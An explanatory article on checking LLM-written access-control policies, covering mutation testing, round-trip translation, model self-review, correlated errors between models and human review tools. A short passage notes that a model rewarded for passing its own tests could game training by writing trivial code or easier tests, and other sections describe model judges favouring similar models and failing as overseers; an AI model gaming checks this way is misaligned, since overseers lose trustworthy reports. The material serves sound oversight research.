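Suppose the payment plan lacks its ceiling on hours, and the faulty policy, "(M and B and A) or (M and N)", has passed its checks. Deleting B from the first rule gives "M and (A or N)", which does not depend on business hours. This mutant passes every remaining check, which shows that nothing in the plan limits payments to business hours. A person who sees that result can add the missing ceiling.

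Mutation testing works better for access policies than for most programs. In most programs, mutants often pass the checks simply because the change doesn't affect behaviour. With Cedar, a solver can determine whether the original policy and the mutant permit the same requests, so these mutants can be discarded automatically. Mutants that add rules are also useful because they can expose actions that the plan leaves unchecked, such as deleting invoices.

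However, mutation testing measures how tightly a plan constrains the policy, so a wrong plan can still get a perfect score. The misread payment plan does, because it accepts only one permit set and rejects every mutant that behaves differently. One of those mutants adds B to the network rule, which produces the correct policy, but the test counts its rejection as a detected fault.

### Translating back and comparing

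Another remedy starts from the formal specification. One model translates it into English, another translates that English into a second formal specification, and a solver compares the two formal specifications. If they differ, some step has changed the meaning. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett developed a method of this kind in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026). According to Vatsa and colleagues, work like this shows that a formal tool can expose a change in meaning and help limit the repair to the part that changed.

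The comparison has to be formal because policies with similar English explanations can grant different access. This happened when Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had models rebuild cloud policies.

A round trip is good at catching slips, such as a condition that a translation drops once and would not drop again, but it cannot catch a misreading that happened before the trip began. The floor "M and N" becomes "finance managers on the corporate network may issue payments at any time", which translates back into "M and N". The two formulas match, but the error is in the step from the company's original sentence to the first formula, the only step the comparison does not cover.

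The English produced in the process may be more useful than the solver's result. "At any time" makes explicit what the original wording left unclear, and a finance director who read it would probably object, whereas the solver would report that everything matched.

### Comparing several translations

Repeated translation does include that first step. Several models, or several runs of one model, translate the original requirement separately, and a solver checks whether the results are equivalent. In the payment example, one translation might permit payments at midnight and another might not. The solver would then return a midnight payment as a case where the two differ. It cannot determine which translation is right, so somebody has to decide whether midnight payments should be allowed.

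How much extra translations help depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose each translation is wrong for 10 percent of requirements. If the errors were independent, three translations would all be wrong for only 0.1 percent of requirements (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of the errors came from wording that misleads every model in the same way, all three would agree on a wrong meaning for about 5 percent of requirements, and even ten translations would hardly reduce that share.

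The VeriFast results suggest that different models make partly different mistakes. On the same inputs, GPT-4o weakened 56 contracts and Gemini 2.5 Pro weakened 17. GPT-4o therefore weakened at least 39 contracts that Gemini did not, and an exact comparison of the two models' versions would have revealed those differences. Both models could have weakened up to 17 of the same contracts, and a comparison might not have caught those.

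Using different models is therefore better than running one model repeatedly, but it doesn't protect against errors or omissions in the document itself. If the company never wrote down its limit on business hours, every translation will omit it.

### Who stated the theorems in Anthropic's proofs?

The largest recent project of this kind mostly avoided the problem by starting from tests that already existed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem, in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines for Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Rocq checks the proofs, so people need to review only the statement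 of each theorem.

Those statements came from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The libraries already had such tests through OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. A fuzz test specifies which part of the library to run and how to pass it an input. To turn it into a theorem, one replaces "these generated inputs" with "every input":

for every input x under 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally

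EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a condition the test's author wrote into the code). The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and assume a formal model of the processor and operating system.

Press accounts differ on who converted the tests into specifications. OpenNET describes the conversion as automatic, while another Russian-language report, *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО*, says that Claude did it. The difference matters less here than it would for an access policy, because a model would have little scope to introduce a misreading. The property is the same for every library and short enough to read, and the choice of what to run came from tests that predate the project.

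Trying to prove these theorems also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are real whether a person or a model wrote the specification.

The drawback is that the theorems guarantee little. A library that decompressed a file into the wrong bytes without crashing would satisfy them unless an assertion compared the result with the right one. Anthropic went further in one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows a published standard. People had agreed on the intended behavior long before, but the standard is in prose, so it still matters who translated it into logic.

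A theorem also covers only the code it refers to. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes a crash in lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory. The proofs cover compression and decompression, but the bug was in the code that reads the archive's headers, which nobody had verified.

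Access rules have no equally simple counterpart to "does not crash". A company may well have old tests of its payment system, including one in which a finance manager tries to pay an approved invoice at midnight and the system refuses. A program can require every future policy to refuse that exact request, but extending the test to all similar requests requires a definition of "similar". The refusal might be due to the hour, the amount or the supplier, and the test records only the outcome. Fuzz tests avoid this problem because the right outcome is the same for every input, but for access rules someone has to specify the reason for the refusal.

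## Can a model's own review or tests replace an independent check?

A company that has no formal specification can still ask the model that wrote a policy, or another model, to reread it, grade it or write test requests for it. These checks don't prove the policy is correct, but they can catch errors if the reviewer and the writer tend to make mistakes on different policies.

### Asking a model to look again

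*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers to school mathematics problems. When GPT-4 looked for mistakes in its answers and answered again, its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round and to 89.0 percent after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, so it never revised a right answer. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 percent.

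Debate between copies of a model did no better than a majority vote. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another reached 83.0 percent accuracy with nine responses in total, while a vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2 percent.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check with certainty, such as colouring a graph or planning how to stack blocks. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, its results got worse on almost all of the puzzles, largely because it rejected correct solutions. When the program judged the answers instead, results improved greatly. Most of that gain remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and simply tried again until the program accepted an answer, so the gain came mainly from having a reliable way to know when to stop.

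Both studies used models from 2023. Newer models, trained to reason at length before they answer, often check their work along the way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as problem solvers and as reviewers. They measured how much a review improves on having none:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

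If 90 percent of a model's policies are right, and 95 percent of those it accepts on review are right, the gain from review is five points. The reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. One likely reason is that they had already checked their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of older models' solutions.

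Lu and colleagues also found that models better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Training for reasoning made this bias worse, but it made models better at checking answers from other model families.

GPT-4's typical mistake was to reject too many good answers, while the reasoning models accept too many of their own bad ones. The newer mistake is more dangerous for access policies. If a good policy is rejected, the model only has to try again, but accepting a bad one can give access to someone who shouldn't have it.

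Reviews helped most with mathematics and with puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. They helped less where checking takes the same knowledge as answering, which is probably closer to what happens when a model compares a policy with an English sentence. To review the payment policy, a model must decide what "unless they are on the corporate network" means, which the policy's writer may have got wrong. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may review better.

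### Training a model to write tests

Self-checking can improve with training. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to alternate between writing code for competition problems and testing it. The model writes test inputs with expected outputs, a Python interpreter runs the code on those inputs, and the model uses the results to revise both the code and the tests.

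The model was trained with at most three turns but kept improving when given more, solving 36.9 percent of the problems at the first turn and 42.4 percent by the nineteenth. Revision corrected 10.56 percent of the programs that were wrong at first and broke only 0.18 percent of those that were right, a great improvement on GPT-4, which tended to break correct answers. A model trained from the same starting point to write code only in a single turn solved 36.5 percent.

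The skill came from outside information, however. For every training problem, Jin and colleagues had a correct solution and a set of reliable tests. The reliable tests scored the model's code, and the correct solution scored its tests:

reward for testing = tests that the correct solution passes / tests that the model wrote

A test with a wrong expected output therefore lowered the reward. Such tests were also discarded during training before they could mislead the model. After training, the correct solutions are no longer available, the system treats every test the model writes as valid, and the interpreter is the only outside source of information.

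A model rewarded for good tests could cheat by writing trivial code that is easy to test. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues never credited the reward for tests to the code the model wrote before the tests.

A policy engine could replace the interpreter, but it would not expose a misreading that the policy and its tests share, such as the one about midnight payments. Shared misreadings are less likely with competition problems because they usually define the right output precisely. An organisation could train a policy-writing model in the same way, but would first need many past policies that it knows to be correct.

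### Separate writers and testers

Another option is to give the two jobs to different models. *Reparo* describes the largest trial of this for access policies, covering 228 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 53 use Cedar, 100 use Rego, and 75 use OpenFGA, a language that derives access from relationships such as "editor of this document".

A search program first collects the code, comments and documentation that bear on access. According to one bookstore application's documentation, publishers may view their own books, but only the code shows that a book's "owner" field holds the publisher's username. A comment elsewhere makes an exception for a publisher named Dante, who may see one particular book that belongs to William.

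Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro then writes a policy from this evidence, without seeing the developers' policy. If the language's validator rejects the result, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to four times for Cedar and twice for the other languages.

| Policy writer | Language | Valid before repair | Valid after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Cedar (rules) | 880 of 887 (99.2%) | 887 of 887 (100%) |
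| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenFGA | 73 of 75 (97.3%) | 75 of 75 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rego | 89 of 100 (89.0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cedar (rules) | 816 of 862 (94.7%) | 854 of 862 (99.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenFGA | 67 of 75 (89.3%) | 75 of 75 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rego | 93 of 100 (93.0%) | 99 of 100 (99.0%) |

The developers' own files did much worse. The validators rejected 55.7 percent of their Cedar rules, 52.7 percent of their Rego policies and 40.6 percent of their OpenFGA models. Some of these failures were superficial, and one repository lacked only a small configuration file.

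To check who gets access, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2 writes test requests from the same evidence and predicts the decision for each. The policy engine runs the requests, and a program counts how often the policy gives the predicted decision:

| Policy writer | Test writer | Cedar | OpenFGA | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 | 82.9% | 98.7% | 78.8% |
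| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 85.0% | 99.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | 82.0% | 98.2% | 80.2% |

The language mattered far more than the choice of models. In OpenFGA, 81.9 percent of the tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

Two people reviewed 390 of the tests, 130 for each language, and judged 93.1 percent correct for Cedar, 96.9 percent for OpenFGA and 91.5 percent for Rego. In Rego, policies and tests disagreed on 20 to 24 percent of requests, but the reviewers rejected only 8.5 percent of the tests, so faulty policies probably caused most of the disagreements. In OpenFGA, policies and tests disagreed on less than 2 percent of requests, yet the reviewers rejected 3.1 percent of the tests. That is only four tests, but if the sample is typical, some faulty tests agreed with the policy.

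Several features of the method can make agreement look better than it should:

- The policy and the tests come from the same evidence, so a gap or a misleading comment affects both.
- When a test and a policy disagree, the system suspects the test first and has a model derive the expected decision again. In the bookstore, this corrected a test that had overlooked Dante's exception. A test that wrongly agrees with the policy gets no such second look.
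- For OpenFGA and Rego, the test writer sees the names that the policy uses, so it cannot test anything for which the policy has no name.
- Each set of tests exercised only 56 to 70 percent of the Cedar rules. Combining both test writers' sets raised this to between 71 and 75 percent.

A photo-sharing application in the same study shows that tests can agree with a generated policy without establishing that it matches what the developers intended. The developers' policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The models were not given his name, and the published example of their output lets any logged-in user view the album. Every test from both test writers agreed with the generated policies. *Reparo* presents the change as a useful generalisation, and the album's name supports that reading. But the tests would also have agreed if the developers had meant to admit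 only JoePublic.

### What shared errors do to a check

Suppose models write 1,000 policies, 100 of which are wrong, and a checker never rejects a correct one. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | No checker | Checker misses 10% of wrong policies | Checker misses 60% because it shares the writer's misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies rejected | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| Policies accepted | 1,000 | 910 | 960 |
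| Wrong policies accepted | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Share of accepted policies that are wrong | 10% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

If e is the share of policies that are wrong and m is the share of those that the checker misses, then

share of accepted policies that are wrong = em / (1 − e + em)

A checker whose errors are mostly separate from the model's cuts the risk to about a ninth, while one whose errors are mostly shared cuts it by less than half. The company may not notice the difference because it sees only the rejections. The weaker checker rejects forty policies instead of ninety, which makes the policies seem more reliable.

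Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each reviewer accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims pass both reviewers. With a correlation of 0.36, about 4.2 percent pass both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers this to about 3.3 percent.

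Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations by having 15 open models judge the same claims, mostly through probes (simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity). With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in different-family pairs. With another type of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, with both models accepting 8.9 percent of false claims, against 8.4 percent for same-family pairs. On average, a second model's disagreement exposed only about 40 percent of the better model's errors. The 60 percent in the table is therefore not an extreme assumption, though the claims tested were general statements, not policies.

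When the researchers replaced the probes with the models' direct yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that the models said yes as often as the probes did, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3 percent of false claims. The models answered without any reasoning, so a reviewer that reasons first may do better.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answers, because the models contradict themselves. Suppose two models are asked whether a requirement allows midnight payments from the corporate network, and separately whether it forbids them. If both models say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. But a model that has consistently misread the requirement will say yes to the first question and no to the second, without contradicting itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no number of unlabelled answers can distinguish a shared,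 consistent misreading from agreement on the truth. On three of their datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted were false, and contradictions could certify only 2 to 11 percent.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. A buyer therefore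 can't tell from product names whether two models are independent.

Similarity also makes model judges more lenient. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 percent of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51 percent against the smaller Qwen model's 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

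A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles the question a policy reviewer faces when comparing a condition with its source sentence. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

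effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items and its best member on 71.8 percent. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli took a third of the items from those on which human annotators disagreed most, which makes the test harder than routine work, but ambiguous sentences are also where a policy reviewer is most needed.

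These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that checking across model families helped most, but much of the difference comes from what each study compared. Lu and colleagues found that an outside reviewer was clearly better than a model checking its own answers. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of different models judging claims that neither had written, and found that the reviewer's accuracy mattered more than its family. A company should therefore avoid having a model approve its own policy, but it shouldn't pick a weaker reviewer only because another company made it.

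### Independent programmers with the same bugs

The problem is older than language models. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities work from the same specification for a missile-defence program without communicating. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared interpretations of ambiguous passages, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

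*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts at the same specification, and 48 passed a first screening. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

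Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than the smallest circle containing them if the points lie almost in a line. Some other failures came from a passage in the specification about angles, which allowed two methods of calculation that gave different results in borderline cases.

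Using different tools made identical failures only a little less common. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%).

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that two shared.

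### Which kinds of independence matter?

A check can be independent of the writer in several ways, and each protects against a different kind of error.

| What differs | Example for the payment policy | Errors it can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A model from another company reviews the policy | Slips peculiar to the writer | Misreadings that many models share |
| Information | The finance director decides whether a midnight payment should succeed | Misreadings, and rules that nobody wrote down | Cases that nobody thinks to ask about |
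| Method | A solver checks every request against a ceiling | Rare combinations that a reader or a few tests would miss | Errors in the ceiling |
| Incentive | The reviewer gains nothing when the policy passes | Weak tests and lenient reviews | Honest mistakes |

When the danger is a shared misreading, what the policy writer and the tester can each see matters most. In a trial on 12 of the Cedar repositories, *Reparo* varied the information given to the writer while the tests still drew on all the evidence. Agreement was 91.9 percent when the writer also had all the evidence and 63.8 percent when it had only the code. Swapping one model for another had changed agreement by less than five points for any language. Limiting the writer's information therefore exposed far more disagreement than changing the model did, although here the tester was the better-informed side.

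The best protection against slips in logic is to check a model's answers with a different method. In graph colouring, for example, the program that checked GPT-4's answers had no more information about the puzzles than GPT-4 did, but it applied the rules without error. A solver can do the same for a policy, though the check is only as good as the specification.

If training rewards a model for passing tests it wrote itself, the training favours whatever makes those tests pass, including easier tests. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Separate rewards, as in ReVeal, reduce the problem during training. When the model is in use, a company can finalise the tests in advance, as AutoCedar does with its checks.

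A second model is usually the cheapest of these options. One full *Reparo* run, including the policy and its tests, took about five minutes per repository and cost between $0.55 and $1.57. At that price, it makes sense to run the comparison routinely and send disagreements to a person. But the company should also have someone review a sample of the policies on which the models agree, because the comparison won't reveal a misreading they share.

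## How can a person confirm that the specification says what was meant?

A human review exposes a shared misreading only if the reviewer knows what the organisation wants. Suppose W is the set of requests that the people responsible for a system want it to allow. A verification plan fits their intent if

L ⊆ W ⊆ U

As before, L is what the floors require and U is what the ceilings allow. A solver can work with both because they come from formulas, but nobody has a formula for W.

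Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe the same difficulty for programs. They treat the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs that no algorithm can recognise. Only the user can tell whether a specification matches that intent, and they think no better design could remove this limit because it is part of the problem itself.

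A finance director who cannot read a formula can still decide whether a manager should be able to issue a payment at midnight. To check the specification, she needs to see it in a form she can judge, translated in a way that doesn't hide its mistakes.

Confirming that a specification says what was meant can take more work than it seems to. *interwhen* (2026) presents a way to generate checks from written policies. It needs people only to confirm that the specification matches the text and has no conflicting or impossible rules. A solver can find the conflicts, so the person mainly has to check that the specification matches the text. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system for enforcing rules on AI agents. Its developers spent a few hours on each of three sets of tasks turning policy documents into formal rules, mostly reading the policy and checking the generated output. They still found wrong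 and missing rules later, while auditing their results.

### One sentence, two specifications

In the requirements for the shared album, the statement that the producer "may also" download tracks has two readings:

reading 1 = (band member or producer) and not under embargo

reading 2 = band member and producer and not under embargo

Both readings deny every download of a track under embargo. For other tracks, the decision depends on who asks:

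| Person asking | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Band member who is also the producer | Permits | Permits |
| Band member only | Permits | Denies |
| Producer only | Permits | Denies |
| Neither | Denies | Denies |

A distinguishing request is a request that one specification allows and another denies. The solver finds one with the same query that tests two policies for equivalence. A reviewer might then see this question: "Ana produced the album but is not in the band. May she download a track?" If the answer is yes, reading 2 is wrong.

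*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) defines such questions for programs in general. A query has the form (φ, ψ₁, ..., ψₖ), where φ describes a family of inputs and each ψ describes one way a program could behave on them. Each candidate program must fit exactly one option, so the user's choice eliminates every candidate that fits a different one. An access request has only two options, permit and deny. If a requirement has eight possible readings, three questions are enough if each one halves the list. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one reading and the reviewer needs seven questions.

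This works only if the right reading is among the candidates. If every candidate treats the corporate-network exception as lifting the limit on business hours, no sample request will reveal a difference between them. The reviewer can still look at sample requests from the one specification, but the choice of samples matters. The misread plan has the floor "M and N", for a finance manager on the corporate network. The solver can fill in the remaining facts arbitrarily. If it sets the time to noon, the finance director sees an ordinary payment and approves it. A tool should therefore vary the facts that a condition leaves out as well as those it mentions. Here the condition leaves out business hours and the invoice's approval, so varying both gives four requests, two of them outside business hours.

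A request also cannot include information that the schema lacks. AutoCedar's schema for the album recorded only whether a user was a producer, not which albums they had produced. A reviewer who approves Ana's request does so because Ana produced this album, but that correct answer would also support the faulty condition from that run, which admits any producer.

Developers can also settle ambiguities by asking questions before anyone writes a specification. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes an agent that looks for undecided choices in a task description, asks up to three or ten questions, depending on the experiment, and then writes a clearer description for another model to formalise. These questions cannot reveal a mistake that the second model makes afterwards.

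### One condition beside its source sentence

AutoCedar's reviewers check one plain-English condition at a time against its source sentence, which is much easier than checking a whole policy against a document.

But the English can hide a small difference in meaning. Suppose the producer condition is explained as "the user is the producer", which matches the source sentence almost word for word, while the formal condition means "the user is a producer". A clumsier explanation, such as "the user is marked as a producer, of any album", would be more useful. AutoCedar also requires an approved condition for every requirement in its intent map, but Vatsa and colleagues point out that this does not show that any condition is right.

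In a blinded study, 14 participants compared Cedar excerpts from AutoCedar with excerpts from policies that a model had written directly. Participants saw the relevant requirements and an access request, then judged which excerpt handled the request better. They chose AutoCedar in 82 of 98 answers, the direct policy in 8, and a tie or neither in 8. The preference was stronger for the medical-records application (52 of 56 answers) than for a gradebook (30 of 42). Participants liked rules that stated limits explicitly and criticised broad permissions and missing schema fields.

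Participants in the study compared two excerpts, and a broad rule looks worse beside a narrow one. A reviewer at work has a single condition and must decide whether it is right, and the study does not measure how often participants would have approved a wrong one. Participants also read Cedar code, so the result is weak evidence about people who need plain English. The study did not test human review inside AutoCedar.

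### Permissions that forbid nothing

Comparing sentences is especially unreliable when the English leaves a prohibition unstated. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran into this when they built a framework that uses a solver to check an AI agent's tool calls before they run. They wanted to translate a 1,242-word policy for an airline's customer-service agent into logical constraints, and tried four methods:

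| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A model writes the constraints directly | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| A model also repairs them, using the solver's error messages | 50 to 60 valid lines, with many essential constraints missing |
| AWS's Automated Reasoning tool writes them | About 600 lines, covering about 95 percent of the policy according to a language-model judge |
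| The same tool works from custom instructions, and people review and correct the result | The version used in the experiments |

The third version looked nearly complete, but many of its rules were too loose. One concerned cancellations. Leaving aside other grounds for cancelling, the generated and intended rules were:

generated: booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

intended: cancellation allowed → booked within 24 hours

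The framework lets a tool call go ahead if the solver can satisfy the rules, the known facts and "cancellation allowed" all at once. Suppose the customer booked three days ago. The generated rule doesn't restrict such bookings, so the solver can set "cancellation allowed" to true and the call goes ahead. The intended rule allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, which contradicts the facts, so the framework would block the call. The framework allows anything the constraints don't exclude, whereas Cedar denies by default and would have blocked the call in either case.

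The English paraphrase of the generated rule is "a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking". Most readers would take this to mean only within 24 hours, so they could approve a faulty rule even though the paraphrase is accurate. A sample request to cancel on the third day would expose the fault.

Winston and colleagues found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and seeing what went wrong. Their evaluation used 50 airline tasks, with four runs of each. With the checker, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29 percent, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Overall success rose only slightly.

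Correcting the rules with the help of the benchmark may have inflated these results. The experiments also did not include a run of the agent with the uncorrected constraints, so we can't tell how much the human review contributed. A language model extracts the facts of each case from the conversation, so even a correct rule can be applied to the wrong booking time.

### A formal query that resembles English

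Councilman and colleagues avoid paraphrase by having the user read the specification itself. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. The user confirms the specification, called a query, which is written in a restricted language that looks like English but has an exact meaning.

They show why this is useful with the instruction "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". Ansible runs on one machine, the controller, and manages others, so the file could go from the controller to a remote machine, the other way, or from one place to another on the remote machine. The researchers meant the last of these. All six models they tried wrote only code that copied from the controller. Comparing the models' answers would have shown agreement on the wrong meaning. A formal query makes the choice visible:

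```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The language also omits details that users may not know. They read "install numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package name for each operating system. Users would not see an error in the knowledge base. A query can leave other details unspecified, such as who should own a new file. Astrogator lists the assumptions that a program makes about these details, so that the user can accept or reject them.

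To test the verifier, each of the six models wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in total. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83 percent) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92 percent). Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 came from a task much like the copying example. These 49 typically took the file from the wrong machine, which gives the right result only if the file there happens to have the right contents. Astrogator's output included this assumption, but the evaluation counted the programs as accepted without asking a user about it.

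Councilman and colleagues wrote all the queries by hand. They expect models could write them, but warn that nobody should trust such a query until the user has confirmed it, because a mistake would lead to a proof of the wrong thing. Their evaluation did not test whether users notice a wrong query.

### Code translated back into English

Another method starts from the finished program. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to translate generated Python into structured English. Fixed rules do most of the translation, so the result is more dependable than a round trip through a model.

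A model then links parts of the user's original request to lines of the English version and flags possible mismatches for the user. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or explain what they meant. After each change, the system updates the program. Finally, a bounded model checker tests the program against properties the user has approved, searching for violations in all runs up to a set limit.

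Yuan and colleagues first studied 394 bugs in programs written by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two programmers judged that 82 percent of DeepSeek's bugs and 83 percent of Opus's would be recognisable in the English version. Nearly half of these came from requests that left something unspecified, such as whether to report an error or return a default value.

The full method raised the share of programs that passed every test from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. In most of these experiments, a language model with access to the correct solution played the user, and real users may be less sure of what they want. The main human study had eight participants, four with little programming experience, who each used the method on two tasks. Their success rate fell between the rates for simulated users with the two models.

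Paraphrasing remains a risk mainly for calls to software libraries, which a model describes in a short phrase. The phrase "remove duplicate rows", for example, omits which copy the program keeps. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the English version separately, because fixed rules produce most of it.

Users also depend on the model to ask about the right lines. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task, which is a lot to answer attentively. Between 55 and 66 percent of the questions led to a change in the code, but the system often missed requirements that the original request never mentioned.

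Cedar rules do not call outside libraries, so a fixed set of translation rules could probably turn a whole policy into English. The translation alone would not reveal the midnight payment, because each of the two payment rules would look as reasonable in accurate English as it does in Cedar.

### A summary of what the policy allows

A reviewer can see the combined effect of the rules if a program calculates it first. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, present PolicySummarizer, which does this for cloud permission policies:

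1. It turns the policy into a formula and builds an automaton, a diagram of states that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It keeps only the resource part of each request, such as a file path, and converts the automaton into a regular expression.
3. A language model rewrites the regular expression in a simpler form.
4. A program measures how closely the two expressions agree.
5. If the agreement reaches a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the simple version. Otherwise it shows the exact one.

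In one example, a musician makes certain songs and lyrics public with a rule that denies access to everything except two kinds of file. The exact expression is over 4,000 characters long. The simplified expression matches it exactly in one short line that names the two folders and file types.

To measure agreement, the program counts text strings up to a maximum length, a technique called model counting:

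J = strings that both expressions match / strings that at least one of them matches

Across 746 policies for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, the average score was 0.93, taking the best of five attempts for each policy. The simplified expression was exact for 689 policies, but for 34 it had almost no overlap with what the policy allowed. With a threshold of 1, the tool would reject every inexact simplification and show the long expression instead.

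A threshold below 1 can let a serious error through, because every string counts equally in the score. Suppose a policy allows access to every file in a reports folder and to one salary file elsewhere, but the summary omits the salary file. If the folder could contain n different file names, J is n / (n + 1), which is almost 1 because n is enormous. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers recommend a threshold of 1 for security-critical reviews.

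The summaries also leave out who may gain access and when. The correct payment policy and the faulty one can both allow a payment on any invoice, so their resource summaries would be the same. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers say the method could extend to users, actions and conditions.

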